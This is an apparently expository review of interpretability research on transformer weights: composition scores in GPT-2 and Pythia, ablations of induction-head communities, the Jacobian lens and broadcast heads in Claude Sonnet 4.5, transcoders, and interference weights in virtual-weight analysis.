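Multiplying out the full matrices for every pair of heads in Pythia-6.9B would take about $10^{17}$ operations. Wang avoids this by writing the squared norm as a trace. For K-composition from head 1 to head 2,

$$\|W^2_{QK}W^1_{OV}\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\!\left(X^\top\,(W^2_QW_Q^{2\top})\,X\,(W^1_VW_V^{1\top})\right),\qquad X=W^2_KW^1_O .$$

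Every factor on the right is only as wide as a head, and $X$ is the small matrix of virtual weights from head 1 to the keys of head 2. Computing the whole map on one consumer GPU takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

### The score to expect by chance

Random subspaces also overlap, so each score needs a baseline. The squared score $C^2$ is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the reader's and the writer's singular directions. The weights are $p_kq_\ell$, where $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared norm in its $k$-th read direction and $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared norm in its $\ell$-th write direction. For random directions, each squared cosine averages exactly $1/d$, so $C^2$ does too, whatever the shares are. The same baseline therefore applies to heads, neurons and embeddings.

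The spread around this level does depend on the shares. Wang gives it exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C^2)=\frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2-\frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2-\frac1d\Big).$$

Wang calls a pair "super-coupled" if its $C^2$ is at least two standard deviations above chance, and "avoidant" if it is at least two below. The table gives the percentage of head pairs in each group.

| Model | Keys: coupled / avoidant | Queries: coupled / avoidant | Values: coupled / avoidant |
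|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over keys, queries and values, 70% to 89% of each model's head pairs belong to one of the two groups. In randomly initialised models, only 2% to 3% of pairs belong to either group.

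These deviations are statistically clear but often modest. For the connection from head 4.7 to head 8.10 in GPT-2 small, $C^2$ is 15.7 standard deviations above chance. Complete orthogonality would be 36 below, so one standard deviation is a thirty-sixth of the chance level, and the pair's $C^2$ is only 44% higher than chance. Its score is about 0.043, compared with 0.036 expected by chance. The median avoidant pair for keys is eight standard deviations below chance. If the spread is the same, its $C^2$ is 22% lower than chance, so "avoidant" heads still overlap a good deal.

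In every model, the values are the only inputs with more avoidant pairs than coupled ones. This fits the low V-composition that Elhage and colleagues found in their small models, but Wang does not settle what causes the pattern.

### Coupling comes before avoidance

In Pythia's public checkpoints, super-coupling for keys and queries develops before avoidance for values. In Pythia-2.8B, 79% of head pairs for keys and 84% for queries were already super-coupled after 1,000 training steps, and none were avoidant. For values, the avoidant share rose from 0% at step 1,000 to 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end of training. Pythia-160M followed the same order, although 7% of its pairs for values were already avoidant at step 1,000.

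When most pairs score above chance and none below, many heads probably read and write some of the same directions. Thousands of pairs are unlikely to have each developed a separate connection so early in training. Heads seem to become more selective later. The super-coupled share for keys in Pythia-2.8B fell from 80% at step 4,000 to 55% at the end of training.

### Near and distant layers

In the map of GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 couple mainly to heads in the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly avoid one another. Heads in layer 0 avoid those in layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly to heads in layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding. The end of the network therefore seems to use some of what layer 0 writes. Neurons throughout the model also read the token embedding. The share of neurons that read it more than chance exceeds the share that read it less than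 chance by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 in layer 11.

Nearly half of all head pairs are super-coupled, so this category is too broad to pick out individual connections. Wang compared each connection with others of the same type and layer distance, such as all K-composition pairs three layers apart. Of 28,512 candidates in GPT-2 small, 1,051 stood out, with an expected false-discovery rate of at most 5%. About 6% of head pairs in neighbouring layers had at least one such connection, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart.

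Wang concludes that communication is long-range, but the percentages don't show that distant heads are more strongly connected than near ones. The standard for standing out is set separately at each distance, so the percentages count exceptions to what is typical at that distance. The coupling in layers 2 to 6 suggests that near heads are more strongly connected.

Which connections rank as strongest also depends on the score used. Yamagiwa and colleagues use a sum of squared cosines, which weights all directions equally. They found that composition scores often favour widely separated pairs of heads, such as V-composition from layer 1 to layer 11, which makes the flow from layer to layer harder to see. Over all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19. Some of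 this drop is inevitable because the selection includes pairs that score high on only one measure.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' measure also did better than the composition score at picking out heads with known roles in two newer models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.268 in BLOOM-560M, compared with 0.141 for the composition score, and 0.251 in Qwen2-0.5B, compared with 0.190. These results suggest that equal weighting works better for finding such heads, but the known roles all come from the indirect-object task.

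### A hub that attends to itself

Yamagiwa and colleagues also looked for hubs, which are heads that best match many others. Head 4.7 of GPT-2 small is a hub for both values and keys. Many earlier heads write output that overlaps more with its values than with those of any other later head, and many later heads have keys that overlap more with its output than with that of any other earlier head.

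Head 4.7 attends almost entirely from each position to itself, so it may collect what earlier heads wrote at a position and rewrite it in directions that later heads use for matching. It would then be a relay in a shared channel. But the stream already carries the earlier heads' original output to the later heads, and the study did not remove head 4.7 to test what it adds.

### Strong links between a few neurons

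Wang's map of GPT-2 small includes 623 million pairs of neurons. If all directions were random, about 14 pairs would have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, and practically none would reach 0.5. The trained model has 140,927 pairs above 0.2 and 2,066 above 0.5, with a maximum of 0.89. Wang calls the pairs above 0.5 "wires".

These numbers are far above chance, but only about one neuron pair in 300,000 is a wire, and the typical pair looks random. Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 wires among its 133 billion pairs, so a larger model doesn't necessarily have more of them. However, its stream is wider, which lowers the typical cosine between random directions from 0.036 to 0.016.

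### Freezing a community of heads

To see whether the map's structure has a function, Wang linked every pair of heads in GPT-2 small that had a selected connection and ran an algorithm that groups densely linked heads. It found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. Such algorithms can also find groups in random networks, so the grouping alone is weak evidence. But in each of ten runs, one community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads. This community also included the previous-token head 4.11, which had the highest K-composition score of any writer for each of the five.

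Wang tested this community on prompts that consist of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first half and 0.21 on the copy, so copying lowers the loss by 12.40 nats. Wang froze each chosen head by replacing its result with the average over all prompts and positions. A frozen head still writes a constant vector but no longer responds to the text. For comparison, Wang also froze random sets of heads with the same number in each layer as the community.

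| Frozen heads | Number | Copying removed | Random sets (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |

Freezing head 4.11 removes hardly any copying, and freezing the other 24 heads removes 13.5%, less than freezing one of the random sets did. Freezing all 25 together removes 72.9%. Head 4.11 and the other 24 can apparently compensate for one another, so testing heads one at a time would miss much of the circuit.

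This is good evidence that the weights can reveal which heads support copying in GPT-2 small, but behavioral tests might have found them too. Wang counted only the five heads with the highest induction scores, and a longer list of induction and previous-token heads might have included many of the other 25. The study also did not test what the other four communities do.

The result is similarly clear in GPT-2 medium, where freezing a community of 47 heads removed 93.4% of copying, compared with 2.0% for random sets and 4.7% for the five strongest induction heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads. Freezing it removed 97.1% of copying, while freezing as many of the remaining heads removed 2.9%. The boundary is therefore meaningful, but a group of 443 heads is too large to call a circuit.

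The evidence from two other models is weaker. In GPT-2 large, random sets as large as the community already removed about a fifth of copying, and freezing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In GPT-Neo, random sets removed 63.5% or 97.1% of copying, depending on how Wang matched them to the community, so the test can't distinguish the community's effect from that of a random set.

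Neurons play a smaller part in copying. Wang ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed less than 1% of copying. Freezing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, while freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1%. Four of the five induction heads have especially weak connections from neurons relative to other heads in their layers, so they seem to depend mainly on other heads.

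### Can two directions carry induction?

Wang also used the map to look for stream directions that matter to the model as a whole. For every matrix $X$ through which a head, embedding or unembedding touches the stream, with its columns in the stream, the method computes $XX^\top$ and scales it to a trace of one. It then adds up the results:

$$S=\sum_X\frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top Sv$ is the total squared score between $v$ and all these matrices, so the eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the components share most. From the top ten, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens, because induction depends on finding the right position. For GPT-2, this comparison uses the model's matrix of position vectors. Pythia has no such matrix, so Wang estimated one from the stream's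 average contents at each position on random text, which means that the method relies on activations as well as weights for Pythia.

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two directions, the experiment replaced the stream $x$ with

$$x-(v_1\cdot x)\,v_1-(v_2\cdot x)\,v_2$$

before every layer and before the unembedding. This removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. Wang excluded GPT-Neo, because random deletions there removed 60% to 98%.

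The table compares this method with two others. One deletes the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text, and the other deletes the two along which the position vectors vary most. Each cell gives the share of copying removed, followed by the rise in loss (in nats) on ordinary text.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Top two of the activations | Top two of the position vectors |
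|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 31.3% / 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 2.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 2.0% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 32.1% / 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 87.9% / 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 68.1% / 9.3 |

In the Pythia models, the rise in ordinary loss undermines the claim that these directions are specific to induction. Guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. After a rise of eight to ten nats, a model that normally has a loss of two or three is about as bad as guessing, or worse, so it can't copy or do much else. The activation directions also remove about as much copying as Wang's in every model except Pythia-160M, and more in two of them.

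The case is better in GPT-2. In the small model, deleting Wang's directions raised the loss on the random first half only from 12.56 to 12.84, but raised it on the copy from 0.25 to 11.89. Loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats. That is less than a quarter of the rise from deleting the activation directions, but about three times the rise from freezing the 30-head community, which removed slightly more copying. Both induction and other computations in GPT-2 evidently depend on these two directions.

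A direction can be widely used without being important for induction. In Pythia-160M, the two directions with the largest eigenvalues are the ones that components share most, but deleting them, regardless of position, removed only 46% of copying. In GPT-2 small, the eigenvalues of $S$ decline smoothly, so they do not separate a few shared channels from the rest of the stream.

### The Jacobian lens

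In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a different set of widely read directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the words that the stream's contents might lead the model to produce, then examined which components read and write these directions.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final stream at the same position and later ones. The matrix of these effects, the Jacobian, differs from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

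$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial x_\ell(t)}\right]\quad\text{for } t'\ge t .$$

Multiplying by the unembedding gives $W_UJ_\ell$, whose rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, are the J-lens vectors. A large dot product between the stream and the row for "spider" means the stream's contents would, on average, make the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens, which covers only the direct path to the output. The Jacobian also includes the responses of the layers in between, so it measures an average total effect, whereas a virtual weight measures a direct effect.

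Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually up to 25, with no negative coefficients. It is not a subspace, because there are more J-lens vectors than stream dimensions and together they can span the whole stream. The part of the stream in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the stream's variance. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, this part often corresponds to concepts that appear in neither the input nor the next word.

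### How strongly MLP layers respond

Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly later components respond to a direction by applying the next MLP layer to it and measuring the length of the output. They divided this length by the median for random directions and called the result the gain. For J-lens vectors, the gain is close to 1 in the early layers, rises to about 10 in the middle layers and falls again near the end. For the write directions of neurons in the preceding MLP layer, it stays near 1 throughout.

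An MLP layer normally receives a whole stream vector, so testing it with one isolated direction is only a rough guide to how it behaves on real text, as the paper notes. The paper also measures the neurons' weights directly. Gurnee and colleagues sorted a large set of learned features into six equal-sized samples by how closely they align with a few J-lens vectors, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's read direction. The best match came from the sample closest to the J-space for up to 42% of neurons and from the furthest sample for 6%, compared with 17% for an even split. In a simpler comparison between J-lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions, the J-lens vectors were the better match 60% to 65% of the time in the middle layers. This is a smaller advantage, since an even split would be 50%.

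*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from and writing to them as ordinary patterns do. This is consistent with the much smaller gain of 10, because the gain measures the size of an MLP layer's output, not the number of connections.

Some of the alignment with read directions follows from the definition of the J-lens. Suppose a later neuron has read direction $r$, write direction $w$ and slope $g'$ at its current input, and let $u_t$ be the unembedding row of token $t$. The neuron's contribution to the gradient of that token's logit is

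$$(u_t\cdot w)\,g'\,r .$$

A J-lens vector is an average of such gradients, so it contains the read directions of later neurons that affect its token. Random directions and neurons' write directions don't have this built-in advantage. Sorting features by their alignment with the J-lens doesn't remove the problem. But the J-lens definition can't fully explain the result, because it is the same in early layers, where the gain is close to 1. It also doesn't explain why many earlier neurons write along these directions, as Gurnee and colleagues found.

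In attention layers, J-space directions stand out most in the value and output matrices of heads, and less in the query and key matrices. Heads therefore seem to move J-space contents between positions more than they use them to decide where to attend.

### Removing the broadcast heads

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. They scored each head's OV matrix on how much it amplifies the vectors and on whether each output resembles its own input more than it resembles the other J-lens vectors. The best 1% of heads in the middle layers by both measures are the "broadcast heads". As a control, they rotated all J-lens vectors together, which keeps the angles between them but changes their relation to the weights. No heads copied the rotated vectors comparably well.

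They then set the output of the broadcast heads to zero and compared the 25 highest-ranked J-lens tokens before and after. In the layers with the largest effect, 67% of the tokens remained in the top 25, compared with 86% when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads therefore matter more for the contents of the J-space than for the next word. Since two thirds of the contents remained, much of the J-space must come from other components, or other heads must be able to replace the ones removed.

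In a more direct test, the researchers added a J-lens vector to the stream throughout a user's message, told the model that someone might have inserted a thought, and asked it to name the thought. Only attention can carry the concept from the message to the positions where the model writes its answer. The model named the concept in 54% of trials, but in 9% when the researchers removed the broadcast heads. Removing random heads instead did not lower the rate.

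In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accept the evidence for broad connections. They helped develop the theory of human consciousness that Gurnee and colleagues compare with the J-space, and wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation. They have reservations about other parts of the comparison, such as whether the J-space has a similarly limited capacity. They also point out that the J-space has no dedicated units, because the neurons that carry it also carry other information.

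The directions are approximate. Each J-lens vector stands for one token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" has no vector of its own. In some early layers of the middle range, the learned features closest to the J-space have an even higher gain than the J-lens vectors, which suggests that the most widely read directions are close to the J-lens vectors but not identical to them. Anthropic has released code for the main methods, but Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers can repeat these measurements only on other models.

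### Private and shared channels

The J-lens is based more closely on real use than Wang's map of the weights, because it averages the effects of changes to the stream over actual prompts. But the gain and the copying scores still come from weights or isolated inputs. In both studies, the ablations are the best evidence that a model uses what the weights suggest, but they cover only a few functions.

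In both studies, most neuron directions have no special connection to later neurons. In GPT-2 small, the typical cosine between two neurons is the value expected by chance, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, neurons' write directions have the same gain as random ones. But an average gain of 1 doesn't rule out private channels. If one later neuron reads a direction strongly and thousands of others ignore it, the layer's output may hardly change. Wang's few thousand wires could be such channels. So could the single directions by which inhibition heads control a mover head, although Merullo and colleagues did not test whether other components read them too.

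If the residual stream is a shared channel, several computations should be able to use the same message. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave a model four prompts that asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. For each prompt, they swapped the amounts of the "France" and "China" J-lens vectors in the stream and left the rest unchanged. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, this edit should have changed at most one answer. However, each prompt asked only one question, so the experiment shows that different computations can read the same direction, but not that they all read it on the same text.

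## Virtual weights between learned features, and why many mislead

Wang's map of GPT-2 small contains 623 million virtual weights between neurons. Each one is easy to compute, but it is informative only if both neurons have a recognisable meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a strong weight from one may matter for one of those things and make no sense for the others. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model with more features than neurons has to spread each feature over many neurons. Researchers therefore often replace neurons with learned features before interpreting the weights. This makes both ends of a connection easier to understand, but many of the strongest connections are still meaningless.

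### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

Neurons work better as units when the analysis covers a single task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each position) were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly when they held all other neurons at their average activations. Circuits made of learned features were no smaller. But the neuron circuit covers only one kind of sentence, and its neurons may do something else in other texts. A virtual weight is the same in every text, so interpreting it requires units with a stable meaning.

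Sparse autoencoders, an early way to find such units, learn to write an activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But they don't simplify the MLP layer itself. A feature before the layer connects to a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the text. If an experiment on one sentence shows that a "Polish surname" feature activates some later feature, English surnames might activate that feature too, and Polish surnames might not activate it in other sentences.

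Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by replacing the whole layer. A transcoder is a much wider MLP layer that imitates the original one but keeps most of its units inactive:

$$z(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1 ,$$

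where the first term rewards accurate imitation and the second, the sum of all activations times a constant $\lambda$, penalises activity. Each unit is a feature. Its row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is its read direction, and its column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its write direction.

As with neurons, the virtual weight from an early feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the dot product $r_t\cdot w_s$ of $t$'s read direction and $s$'s write direction. For tokens, the entries of $r_t^\top W_E$ show how strongly each token directly activates $t$. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it mainly detects Eastern European surnames.

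To test how much they could learn from such weights, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what some features do without looking at the texts that activate them. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they traced its strongest connections back to earlier features, which they identified by their token weights. These included features for a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and confirmed this when they looked at the texts.

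They also compared features with neurons on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should choose a later year. They kept only the most variable units of one MLP layer and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units kept, the transcoder did better than the original neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer, so its weights describe an approximation of the model.

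### What the strongest weights connect

A feature that matters for many layers has to be amplified repeatedly, because the residual stream gets longer with depth. Ordinary transcoders, trained one layer at a time, then learn a copy of the feature in each of those layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders instead. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate write direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The virtual weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the dot product of $t$'s read direction with everything $s$ has written by then:

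$$V_{st}=r_t\cdot\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}w_s^{\ell} .$$

The Anthropic researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder and tested the result on prompts from which they had removed the easy cases. The most likely next token stayed the same on about half of these prompts.

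They then read the virtual weights without choosing a prompt. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, some of the strongest connections made sense, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many had no clear relation to games. For 1,000 features, they also checked whether the two features in each connection were ever active together across about 150 million tokens, and many pairs never were. Even among positive weights larger than 99.9999% of all weights, a substantial share connected such pairs.

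If two features are never active together in a sample of text, a positive weight between them has no visible effect on the model's behaviour there. The weight might still matter in other text, so Ameisen and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. The argument doesn't work for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be the reason the second feature is never active alongside the first.

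### Two corrections for joint activity

Multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of joint activity filters out many of the unused connections. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution of $s$ to $t$ over all tokens, counted only where $t$ is active:

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{st}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st} .$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations, and $\mathbf 1(a_t>0)$ is one if $t$ is active and zero otherwise. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which $t$ is strongly active:

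$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st} .$$

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, always with activation 4. It has a virtual weight of 3 to feature A, which is never active on those tokens, and a weight of 0.2 to feature B, which has activation 1 on eight of those tokens and on 12 others. The weight to A has an ERA and a TWERA of zero. The weight to B has an ERA of $\tfrac{32}{1000}\times0.2=0.0064$ and a TWERA of $\tfrac{32}{20}\times0.2=0.32$. B therefore ranks above A by both measures, although the virtual weight to B is 15 times smaller.

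With TWERA, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But TWERA can overcorrect by giving high scores to some extremely small virtual weights between features that are often active together. Like correlated neurons, two features can be active together even if one hardly affects the other. Both measures also miss inhibition, because a feature that always silences its target gets a score of zero, the same as a feature that does nothing.

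Restricting the set of features can work better than correcting the weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most virtual weights among these features made sense. For instance, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" connect to features for sums ending in 5. The drawback is that someone has to choose the domain first.

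### Why circuit tracing turned to single prompts

An average of 235 of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are active on any one token. An attribution graph includes only features active on a given prompt, so a meaningless weight between two features that never occur together can't appear in it. The graph scales each connection by the activation of its source, and also includes connections through attention heads, with the attention patterns frozen. According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), avoiding meaningless weights was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs.

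However, a graph explains only one prompt and leaves out why the model attends to particular tokens. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that an induction head found this token because "Aunt" came before it, which the older analysis of QK circuits could explain. A graph also leaves out inactive features, even though their inactivity may matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, so explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires looking at features outside the graph.

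The features themselves can also misrepresent the model. *Circuit Tracing* reports that when the researchers disturbed the stream, the replacement model's response one layer later was similar to the original model's (cosine of about 0.8), but the difference grew over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives the example of a toy model whose real circuit has several steps. A cross-layer transcoder can learn a sum of one-step circuits that produces the same outputs, and the transcoder's virtual weights would then suggest direct connections where the model uses a chain.

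### A toy model with known connections

Meaningless connections would arise even with perfect features, because too many connections have to share the narrow stream. Olah and colleagues call this "weight superposition". They studied it in a small network where they chose the right connections themselves.

The target is $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax-0.1)$, with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The matrix $A$ consists of eight separate blocks, and about 10% of the entries in each block are nonzero, which makes roughly 205 connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The network has to imitate this target through only 16 dimensions:

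$$h=W_{\mathrm{down}}x,\qquad y'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{up}}h+b),\qquad U=W_{\mathrm{up}}W_{\mathrm{down}} .$$

The matrix $U$ contains the virtual weights and should resemble $A$, but its rank is at most 16. In the trained network, the weights that implement real connections overlapped in size with the others, so no cutoff separated them. The overlap disappeared when training ran to convergence. In a simpler version, where each input only had to reach its own output, two networks trained from different random starting points both had clearly positive weights for the real connections, but the other weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

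"Interference" can mean the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if training could set each virtual weight separately. Alternatively, a whole virtual weight can count as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. Measuring either kind takes a lot of computation, because ten million features have $10^{14}$ ordered pairs, and one would have to train or remove the weight for each pair.

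Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt the toy model but kept $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ fixed during training. They compared low-compute measures such as ERA and TWERA with their own method, which learns a ranking of the weights by training with many different numbers of weights kept. Their method and another based on averaged gradients both recovered the important connections far better than the low-compute measures. When they kept only the weights their method ranked highest, the network reached a lower loss than with all the weights. Better rankings are therefore possible, at least for 16,384 weights.

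Interference weights are still part of the model's computation, and unusual inputs could activate them. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce an error. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

### Expanding a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional stream, four heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back at the end to keep the model's output the same.

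They then multiplied out all connections. In the table, $W_E$ has a column for each of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Connection | Virtual weights | Number, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | $W_UW_E$ | 21.0 |
| The same, through a head | $W_UW_{OV}W_E$ | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature | $W_{\mathrm{enc}}W_E$ | 21.0 |
| The same, through a head | $W_{\mathrm{enc}}W_{OV}W_E$ | 83.9 |
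| Feature to logit | $W_UW_{\mathrm{dec}}$ | 16.8 |
| Attention score between two tokens or positions | $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$ | 104.9 |

The original model has about 2.9 million parameters and the expanded one about 331 million virtual weights.

In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". It gets this right, although none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the path through attention scores "ely" highest, and the path through the MLP layer scores "ATION" highest. All three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total score.

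The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Badly chosen features can't explain it, because it connects one token directly to another and doesn't depend on the transcoder.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson ask how much each weight changes the model's predictions and whether it improves them. They call these properties "effectiveness" and "helpfulness".

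Effectiveness estimates how far the predicted probabilities would move if one removed the weight. Let $a$ be the vector of the weight's contributions to all logits on a given token, and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. Then

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of the entries of $a$ when each logit counts in proportion to its probability. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in nats. For a weight $w$ that affects only the logit of token $j$, and whose source has activation $s$, the formula becomes

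$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A weight's effectiveness depends heavily on the probability of its target. When the source has activation 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.00002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.1, which is 5,000 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other paths always keep its target improbable.

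Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. For a weight to a single logit, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+s\,w\,\mathbf 1(j\text{ comes next})\Big].$$

For a positive weight, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight leaves more probability for other tokens. The second term is positive whenever token $j$ comes next. For "IN" and "utions", this term is always zero on the training data, so the weight's helpfulness is negative.

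This weight is only slightly harmful, because its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight from "IN" is to "T", followed by "E", and all the top tokens by effectiveness are plausible upper-case endings.

### Where a large weight can be trusted

The size of a virtual weight was sometimes a good guide. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text raise the logits of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the order. For a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights go to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, but some of the weights that remain near the top are harmful.

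A feature's negative weights can matter more than its largest positive ones. One feature that detects line breaks in code gets its largest positive inputs from token positions, but nearly all of this input cancels out because the direct input is almost exactly opposite to the input through attention. Its most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention activates the feature in code, and these negative weights keep it inactive except at line breaks.

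To see whether this holds across the model, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen so that very high and very low effectiveness were well represented. Weights with low effectiveness barely changed the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those with the highest effectiveness were all helpful. In each of the six groups in the table, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training apparently corrects harmful weights only when they strongly affect predictions.

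### Removing most weights still leaves too many

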